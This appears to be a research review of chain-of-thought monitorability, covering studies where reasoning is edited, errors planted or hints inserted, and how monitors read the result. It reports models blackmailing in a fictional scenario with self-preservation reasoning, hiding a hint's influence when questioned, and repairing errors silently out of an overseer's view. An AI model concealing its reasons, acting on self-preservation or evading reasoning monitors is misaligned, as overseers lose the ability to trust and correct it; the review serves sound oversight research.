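To learn whether an internal difference affects the output, an experimenter has to alter it, as Phan and colleagues did with their critique vector. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, ran this kind of test on ordinary chat models. They measured the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities,

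$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain of the next token and 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely. It was three to four times lower when a model continued its own text than when it continued other text. Each of five models also had lower entropy on its own answers than on the other models' answers to the same prompts. The effect was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion.

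Some activations in Llama 3.1 70B track how unexpected the latest token was. Pushing these towards their values for an unexpected token raised the output entropy, so this signal affects what the model outputs. The entropy could also be read from the activations with a probe, but pushing those activations hardly changed anything. Probing alone would not have shown this difference between the two signals.

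### Reactions when nobody asks

Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, altered the answers of 19 open-weight models as they wrote, without warning them. Whenever a model wrote "the", software replaced it with an unrelated word such as "scarf", and the model continued from there. Cetoli used 100 simple factual questions and 100 replacement words, plus the phrase "Mandela effect".

After a replacement, all 19 models became less certain of their next tokens. The average surprisal, which is $-\ln p$ for a token with probability $p$, rose by 0.06 to 0.54. This means the typical probability of the tokens the models chose fell by 6% to 42% (own calculation). One would expect the same after any nonsense word, so the rise doesn't show that the models recognised interference.

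Between 1% and 46% of replies remarked on the odd word, depending on the model. Fewer than 0.1% said that one word had been replaced with another. Some models instead gave an innocent explanation. When "rowboat" appeared in an answer about the days of the week, Qwen2.5-72B apologised and wrote that it had meant to say "That's all!"

The test makes it unusually hard for a model to report the problem correctly, because the software also corrupts the model's description of it. One model tried to say which word was wrong and produced "Lantern is replaced with lantern". Most of the models could still have written that something was interfering with their words, without naming the word, but they almost never did.

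### Reports when someone asks

Napa and colleagues asked directly. They tested GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B-Thinking on science, general knowledge and competition maths. They used six kinds of edit:

- inserting an irrelevant step
- deleting one step
- deleting the second half of the trace
- paraphrasing one step
- paraphrasing all the reasoning supplied
- replacing the reasoning with another model's

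In the detection tests, half of the traces contained an edit, so guessing would score 50%. Without a warning, the models did no better than guessing. When the prompt warned that someone might have modified the reasoning, most scores were only modestly higher, and many were statistically indistinguishable from chance. On the science and general knowledge questions, the models mostly failed to notice even when the second half of a trace had been removed.

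The models did about as well on other models' traces as on their own. The test used only 200 general knowledge questions, so it could have missed a difference of up to about 10 percentage points (own calculation), but it gives no sign that the models have an advantage with their own reasoning. They seem to check the text for anything odd, regardless of which model wrote it.

The results for finding an edit support this. Here the prompt told the models that the trace contained an edit and what kind it was. On the general knowledge questions, they located an irrelevant sentence about the Amazon rainforest in 42.5% (GPT-OSS) to 89.5% (Qwen) of cases. For a deleted or paraphrased step, every model's success rate was in the low single digits. The rare successes depended on a break in a pattern. For example, Kimi once found a deletion because the reasoning went through the answer options in order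 but skipped H.

When the inserted sentence was relevant to the problem but didn't follow from the previous step, detection fell well below 50%. That is strange, since a model that always answered "no" would score about 50%. The scoring software may have counted missing or badly formatted verdicts as wrong. Either way, the models did well at detecting the rainforest sentence but not this less obvious insertion.

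*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* describes a test that uses everyday preferences, such as whether a model prefers indie or blockbuster games. The researchers kept only questions that a model answered the same way across seven wordings. They then inserted text that argued for the other option, let the model continue, and asked it whether any of its earlier text came from someone else.

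When asked whether text had been inserted, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered yes in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where the text was. It never answered yes when the text was its own. It went back to its usual preference without reporting the insertion in 25% of cases when the text was in a thinking block, 28% when it was in an earlier turn, and 12% when it was at the start of the answer.

Reporting an insertion and returning to the usual answer depended on different things. When another model had reworded the inserted text, Opus's odds of reporting it were almost five times as high, but its odds of returning to its own preference hardly changed. When the text argued against its preference instead of for it, Opus's odds of departing from the inserted position were about 32 times as high, but its odds of reporting the insertion were only about 1.7 times as high. A reasoning model could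 likewise reject a wrong step because it conflicts with the problem, without any sign that someone else wrote it.

### Why the detection rates differ

Opus's results are closer to those of Napa's models than they first appear. Napa's group report accuracy over edited and unedited traces together, while the 9% to 35% covers edited text only. With equal weight on both,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{detection rate} + (1 - \text{false alarm rate})}{2}$$

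For Opus, this gives about 55% to 68%, also only modestly above chance. Three open-weight models in the same study (Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3) had detection rates near zero.

Detection depends heavily on how the question is asked. The standard question required an immediate answer. When Opus could reason first, it detected up to 95% of the insertions in thinking blocks. Warning Opus before it continued the text raised detection by 24 to 28 percentage points. The warning also raised the rate at which Opus returned to its own preference by 17 to 45 points, so telling models about possible edits can change the recovery rate that a test is meant to measure.

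However, the 95% probably overstates how well Opus would detect changes to its real chain of thought. Outsiders can't write in the real one, so the researchers put a thinking tag in the visible answer instead. When Opus suspected an insertion in a thinking block, 97% of its explanations cited the unusual structure, mainly this tag. These explanations may not give the real cause of its suspicion, but the tag is an obvious clue that would be missing if its real chain of thought were changed.

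The results differ most on paraphrasing. Von Recum's probes detected it almost perfectly, while the models in Napa's study, when asked, often did no better than chance. The paraphrases themselves may partly explain the difference. In von Recum's study, Qwen turned casual reasoning into formal prose, whereas the model that paraphrased for Napa's group had to keep the formatting as close to the original as possible.

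A model may also be unable to report what a probe can read. Asvin G. and Lindsey asked Llama 3.1 70B to think of a food, began its answer with "Haggis is", and had it judge whether someone had supplied that opening. The model judged this by comparing the answer with a topic it had settled on while processing the question. When the researchers replaced the internal values stored for the question with those from a prompt that had asked about haggis, the model stopped reporting the insertion, even when they replaced the values after it had finished its answer. The part of this change that overlapped with the signals for surprise and entropy had no effect on the verdict. So in this model, the signal that lowers confidence after foreign text is separate from the process that produces its reports. Llama 3.1 is an older chat model, though, and reasoning models may work differently.

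Von Recum's group tested open-weight models, most of them much smaller than Napa's, and did not warn the models about the changes. The models therefore probably seldom recognized the changes as someone else's edits. That removes one reason to distrust the recovery rates, but other factors can also make planted errors easier to recover from.

### Planted and natural errors

A model that makes an error on its own may make it again when it checks that step, whereas a planted error can be in a step that the model would have got right.

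Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, found a large gap of this kind. They trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to multiply four-digit numbers or solve small Sudoku puzzles. In a fifth of the training solutions, a program replaced between one and four steps with wrong ones. After each, it added "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. The group then cut solutions right after their first error and let the models continue. Some of these errors came from the program, and others came from a version of the same model that had trained only on correct solutions. The table gives the published rates in per cent:

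| Model and task | Outcome | Planted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | Recognised | 94 | 8 |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | Recognised | 83 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Recognised | 100 | 78 |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Corrected | 99 | 40 |

The natural errors in multiplication were of a familiar type, since the program reproduced at least 95% of them exactly when given 10,000 tries at the same step. The difference must therefore lie mostly in where they occurred. When a model recognised an error but failed to correct it, it almost always wrote the same wrong step again.

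These models had learned to correct only planted errors, so the gap is probably smaller in reasoning models, which encounter their own mistakes during reinforcement learning. But even a strong model can make mistakes that it would easily spot elsewhere. According to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), leading models wrote proofs with trivial logical errors, such as deriving a contradiction from one statement and the negation of a different one. When shown such steps separately, the models consistently rejected them and rated the problems as trivial.

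Planted text may also influence a model less than text the model wrote itself. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences expressing, for example, doubt or ethical concerns into the reasoning of models that were about to blackmail someone in a fictional scenario. Handwritten sentences hardly changed how often the models went on to blackmail. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects, in some cases preventing all the blackmail. Sentences that the same model had written in other contexts worked no better than handwritten ones, so the effect probably depended on how well a sentence fitted its context, not on who wrote it. If the same is true of wrong steps in maths, a planted error will do less harm than one the model makes itself.

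Models seem to recover from natural failures much less often than from planted errors. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that reasoning models recovered from 23.0% of the failures in their own traces on a set of visual puzzles, compared with more than 90% after most planted errors in von Recum's maths test. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because natural failures are concentrated in hard problems and von Recum's test used easy ones.

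A fair comparison would keep the problem and the preceding reasoning the same. The tester would sample the model's next step many times from an unedited prefix, keep the steps that a checker confirms are wrong, and let the model continue from each. The tester would then compare how often the model recovers from these steps with how often it recovers from a wrong step planted at the same point. The wrong steps have to come from the tested model, whereas the genuine errors Tsui included came from another model's solutions. The problems would also need to be harder than von Recum's, or the model would produce too few wrong steps to study.

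## Whether the answer depends on the written reasoning

A model can reach the right answer after an intervention in at least three ways. It may correct the altered text in writing, it may correct the error without showing this in the text, or it may never have relied on the altered text. All three count as recovery in Von Recum's scores.

The difference matters to anyone who oversees a model by reading its chain of thought. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), defines monitorability as how well people can tell from the available evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. A written correction helps because the text shows both the error and the model's response to it. If the model corrects the error silently, the text leaves out something that decided the answer. If the model didn't rely on the text, reading it may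 reveal little about where the answer came from.

However, a model can ignore one step and still depend on its chain of thought. Suppose it skips a garbled step and solves the problem again over the next twenty paragraphs. The answer then depends on those paragraphs, which an overseer can read. The chain of thought is much weaker evidence if the model would have found the answer without writing any reasoning.

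### What the recovery scores leave open

A recovery rate of 98% is compatible with any mix of these explanations, but some of the study's other observations narrow them down.

The visible corrections are the most direct evidence. In all four replies that von Recum and colleagues print, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B comments on the inserted text. But these replies come from one model working on one problem, and the paper doesn't report how many of the 2.9 million continuations contain such a comment. The doubt rate can't replace that figure because it is an average over sentences.

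Failures are better evidence than recoveries that a model's answer depends on the written reasoning. Paraphrasing the text before the cut lowered six models' accuracy, which could not have happened if they had ignored that text. The same argument applies to EXAONE-Deep-32B's failures after an early off-topic sentence. But these failures may show only that the models depend on the text's style or topic. A large loss of accuracy after a wrong step would be evidence that they depend on its content, but on maths that loss was tiny.

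The experiment in which one model finished another's reasoning also suggests that the models relied mainly on what they wrote after the cut.

### Dependence rises with difficulty

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) ran a similar experiment and sorted the outcomes. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. They altered some steps by changing a number or an operator, and others by confidently asserting a wrong option or ruling out the right one.

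Another language model then checked each continuation for silent bypass (the tested model carries on correctly without mentioning the change), self-correction (the tested model points out the inconsistency) and error propagation (the tested model follows the altered step to a wrong answer). The table shows the percentages for Gemma-2-9B, a Google chat model without reasoning training.

| Questions | Accuracy without a change | Silent bypass | Self-correction | Error propagation |
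|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | 86.5 | 94.5 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| Multiple-choice knowledge | 74.8 | 41.5 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard puzzles | 57.9 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 40.9 |

On the easy maths problems, Gemma almost always reached the right answer and almost never mentioned the error. On the hard puzzles, two-fifths of the continuations went wrong.

These rows also differ in the kind of change, because only the maths problems had altered numbers and operators. To separate this from the difficulty of the task, Jia and Mu used numerical changes on a harder set of arithmetic problems, where 64.5% of the errors propagated, and verbal changes on the grade-school problems, where only 6.5% did. So the difficulty of the task mattered much more than the kind of change.

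Some of the rise may come from hard questions that Gemma first got right by luck. Such luck can't explain all the failures, because the wrong continuations reused more words from the inserted text than the silent bypasses did.

Among the knowledge questions, error propagation ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in the global facts category. Factual questions need few steps of reasoning, so a model that is unsure of a fact may defer to a confidently worded statement in its chain of thought. The model would then depend on the text, but not because it needed an intermediate result.

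The split between silent and visible recovery is much less certain. When Jia and Mu judged the recovered continuations again with four different prompts, the share counted as silent ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. Two people who labelled 500 continuations agreed with each other on 97.4% but with the original judge on only 76.0%, mostly because they labelled as silent bypass what the judge had labelled as self-correction. The prompt that gave 89.2% matched their labels most closely, so silent recovery was probably more common than the table suggests.

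Jia and Mu also tested R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of the nine models in von Recum's study. The model followed errors less often than the ordinary chat models, and the judge counted more of its recoveries as self-correction. The self-correction result depends on the same unreliable labels.

They conclude that the chain of thought is uninformative on easy tasks, and that on hard tasks errors spread before a monitor can act. Both claims seem too strong. A model that ignores a planted false number has not used that number, but its own unaltered reasoning may still be informative. A model that follows a false step does so in readable text, where a monitor could catch it if the system waits for the monitor before acting on the answer.

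### Models that follow a hint and don't admit it

A maths problem usually contains something that contradicts a wrong step. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead used requests with no single right answer, such as listing the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. When their reasoning was not altered, the models included Albert Einstein more than 99% of the time.

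The researchers then began the chain of thought with a sentence that told the model to leave Einstein out. The reason given was hatred of humans in the extreme version, and misuse of his name by pseudoscientific groups in the plausible version. They sampled 100 answers to each of 50 requests from each of three models under each of three conditions, for a total of 45,000. Afterwards they asked the models why they had not mentioned the item. The table gives the results as percentages.

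| Model | Item listed, no hint | Item listed, extreme hint | Item listed, plausible hint | Influence admitted, extreme hint | Influence admitted, plausible hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7 | 26.4 | 43.6 | 5.1 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8 | 8.1 | 7.1 | 17.9 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6 | 7.8 | 13.9 | 1.0 | 14.2 |

The inserted sentence clearly changed the answers, but it was an instruction about what to write, and nothing in the request contradicted it. That made it much easier to follow than a false step in a solution. The result shows that text in the chain of thought can control an answer, but not that models usually need their reasoning to find one.

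On average across the three models, 92% of the explanations given after an extreme hint did not disclose its influence (own calculation). The models often gave another reason, such as wanting a range of scientific fields.

The rates for plausible hints are harder to interpret. According to the paper, the researchers asked the follow-up question only when the item was missing. But their 30,000 follow-ups match the total number of answers with a hint, including those that still listed the item. If the published rates cover all of these answers, DeepSeek-R1 may have acknowledged a plausible hint's influence in up to 63% of the cases where it left the item out, instead of 35.3%. For extreme hints, the overall rate would still be at most 9.3% (own calculations).

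These failures occur in what a model writes when someone questions it later. The hint stays in the original chain of thought, where an overseer can read it. So the experiment is a good reason not to rely on a model's later explanations, but it isn't a reason to avoid reading the original chain of thought.

### Reasoning moved from one decision to another

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, as it moved through a small grid. The model had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The researchers interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose one of four moves.

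They also transplanted the beginning of the reasoning from one decision into another. The forced moves followed the transplanted text, which is fairly direct evidence that the text influenced the choice. Editing the model's activations during the reasoning, by contrast, gave them only limited control.

The forced move came immediately after the transplanted text, though, so the model had no chance to reject it. In von Recum's example, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B followed the unrelated opening for a while before it returned to the problem. If the experimenters had forced an answer right after the insertion, they might have counted a failure. The two designs measure different things, and a complete test would include both.

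Okcu's group also found that the model's preferred move typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, the reasoning included a clear statement of a choice. The preference had settled before that statement in 99.87% of them, by a median of 523 tokens. An overseer who waits for the statement will therefore usually learn of the preference late. The earlier text may still have produced the preference, as the transplants suggest, but a reader may not be able to tell from it which move the model will prefer.

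### When a model can't do without its chain of thought

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) argues mathematically that for some tasks the answer must depend on the chain of thought. The argument starts from the fact that a transformer, the standard design for language models, computes each token in a fixed number of layers. A longer problem gives each layer more to process but doesn't add layers, so the number of consecutive steps stays the same. Each token the model writes and reads back gives it another round of computation, so a chain of 1,000 tokens gives it 1,000 rounds.

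He's group call the best accuracy that any computation with a fixed number of steps can reach the ceiling of the task. (The size of the computation may grow with the length of the problem, but only at a polynomial rate.) Their Theorem 3.1 covers the following procedure:

1. The model writes its chain of thought as usual.
2. Someone replaces the chain with text that doesn't depend on its content, such as a row of dots or a restatement of the question.
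3. The model answers at once.

The whole replacement and answer now take only a fixed number of rounds. Accuracy therefore can't exceed the ceiling, however the developers trained the model:

$$\text{accuracy lost} \ge \text{accuracy with the chain} - \text{ceiling}$$

If a model gets 95% of the problems right with its chain and the ceiling is 70%, replacing the chain lowers its accuracy by at least 25 percentage points. If the ceiling is 100%, the theorem doesn't guarantee any drop.

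One task with a very low ceiling is to combine a long sequence of rearrangements of five objects, where each rearrangement comes from a set of 60. A model can solve it perfectly by writing down the running result after each one. He's group used earlier work in complexity theory to put the ceiling for long sequences at chance, which is 1 in 60, or 1.7%. Small transformers that they trained on this task solved it with their chain of thought and fell to chance without it.

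Nobody knows how much the answers to ordinary maths problems can depend on the written reasoning. He et al. erased the chains of open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on two sets of competition problems, MATH-500 and AIME, and accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences did not reduce accuracy, but shuffling the tokens reduced it as much as erasing the chains. A finished chain usually states the answer somewhere, so the model only has to find it, even when the sentences are out of order.

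The theorem limits how much a model can repair silently. On a task with a low ceiling, a model can't silently redo a long calculation, so the work has to happen in the text that remains or in the text that follows. A model could easily fix a small error silently, such as the false sum 3 + 4 = 6 in Phan's experiment, because the correction takes so little computation. The theorem does not predict that models will fail after von Recum's interventions, because those models continue to write after the cut, and every new token adds another round of computation.

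The theorem is of limited use to an overseer for two reasons. It describes what happens as problems get longer, so it gives no figure for a particular olympiad problem. It also doesn't require the chain to be honest or even readable, so it would still hold if a model did the necessary work in a private notation.

### Inserted text and resampled text

Most of these experiments insert text that the model was unlikely to write. Macar and colleagues argue that this can understate how much the reasoning influences the answer, because such text breaks the flow and prompts the model to correct it. Their blackmail tests, described in the previous section, support this.

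They instead resample the reasoning, so that the model itself writes every word. To test whether a sentence matters, they cut the trace just before it and let the model continue 100 times. They then compare the outcomes of continuations that begin with a sentence of a different meaning to the outcomes of those that include the original sentence.

After a sentence is removed, a model often writes the same idea again later. The researchers therefore repeat the removal until the idea stays out of the trace, and they call the number of attempts the sentence's resilience. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after about one to four attempts. Removing them hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail, so a motive can appear in the trace and still have little effect on the action. Sentences that planned the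 blackmail had a larger effect.

When von Recum's group replaced a step with a paragraph from Wikipedia, the model could write the lost step again, so a correct answer doesn't show that the step was unnecessary.

Macar's group also looked for influences that the written reasoning leaves out. They gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." For each of 40 questions, they found a reasoning trace in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the question, gave the model longer and longer portions of that trace, and let it finish from each one.

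The more of the trace the model received, the more often it gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. The answer therefore depended on the written reasoning, even though the reasoning didn't mention the hint that had biased it. Such dependence is necessary but not sufficient for the faithfulness an overseer wants. The model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had seen a hint, so an outside influence can suppress the checks that von Recum's group associates with recovery.

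The objection to inserted text has limits. Although Hao's hints were crude and unnatural, the models followed most of them. Inserting text is also the right way to test some practical risks, because a model doesn't write its own search results or an attacker's instructions. Resampling is better for studying the model's own reasoning, but it can only produce steps the model sometimes takes.

Resampling every sentence also takes a lot of compute. With 100 continuations per sentence, a trace of 144 sentences needs 14,400 continuations, compared with the 280 that von Recum's group sampled for each trace (own calculation). A tester could avoid most of this computation by resampling only a few sentences per trace.

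### Monitorability as models improve

In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, the company reports that monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, scores this by multiplying two rates:

$$\text{score} = \text{share of misbehaviour caught} \times \text{share of harmless cases cleared}$$

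A monitor that catches 90% of the misbehaviour and clears 80% of the harmless cases scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0. The score doesn't measure a model's ability to recover from errors.

Researchers from several companies and institutes warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that the chain of thought might be a fragile source of information. In March 2026, OpenAI still described its models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. By 10 November it was more pessimistic, and its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they become more intelligent.

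The November report relies on two indirect measures. The first is how well a model performs without a chain of thought, which improved with some changes to the models' architecture and with lower perplexity (better text prediction) before fine-tuning. The second is controllability, or how far a model can shape what it writes in its reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can both increase controllability. OpenAI rightly calls these measures imperfect. A model that can solve a problem without written reasoning may still use it when allowed, and a model that can disguise its reasoning might not do so.

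Other evidence from late 2026 is broadly consistent with this. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the UK institute's pre-release tests of leading models, many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) also links lower perplexity to better performance without written reasoning.

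The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. This stage uses no monitor, so it doesn't teach the model to satisfy one. The extra training improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning other training had made less informative. In models without that problem, it made the chain of thought more relevant to the final answer.

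### What a robustness score can add

A robustness score alone can't show whether a model is easy to monitor, because models will recover more often if they get better at checking their work or if they need their written reasoning less. If OpenAI's expectation is right, future models could score higher on von Recum's test while their reasoning becomes less useful to an overseer.

If training like Bakker and Anwar's makes answers depend more on the chain of thought, planted errors might cause more wrong answers. A tester who looked only at recovery would then mistake an improvement in monitorability for a setback.

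To make the score more informative, a tester could run each problem once more with the chain of thought erased and an immediate answer, as He's group did. The results would then fall into these groups:

| After the intervention | Model also solves the problem without a chain | Model fails without a chain |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, written correction | An overseer can see the correction, but the model may not have needed it | Good evidence of a visible repair |
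| Right answer, no written correction | The model may not have needed the altered text | The model used other text or made a small silent repair |
| Wrong answer | The inserted text probably misled the model | The text misled the model, or it lost a step it needed |

This matters most for easy problems. Suppose a model recovers on 570 of 600 problems, or 95%, but can solve 400 of them without written reasoning. If all 30 failures are among the other 200, the model recovers on only 85% of the problems for which it needs written reasoning (own calculation). A strong model might solve many of von Recum's problems without written reasoning.

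The tester would also have to count the written corrections. The labels in Jia and Mu's study changed considerably with the judge's prompt, so at least two people should label a sample first. Their definition of a correction should require the model to identify the inserted error, so a bare "Wait" wouldn't count. The result would measure how often a model that receives false text in its reasoning leaves a readable sign that it rejected the text, which OpenAI's two measures don't cover.
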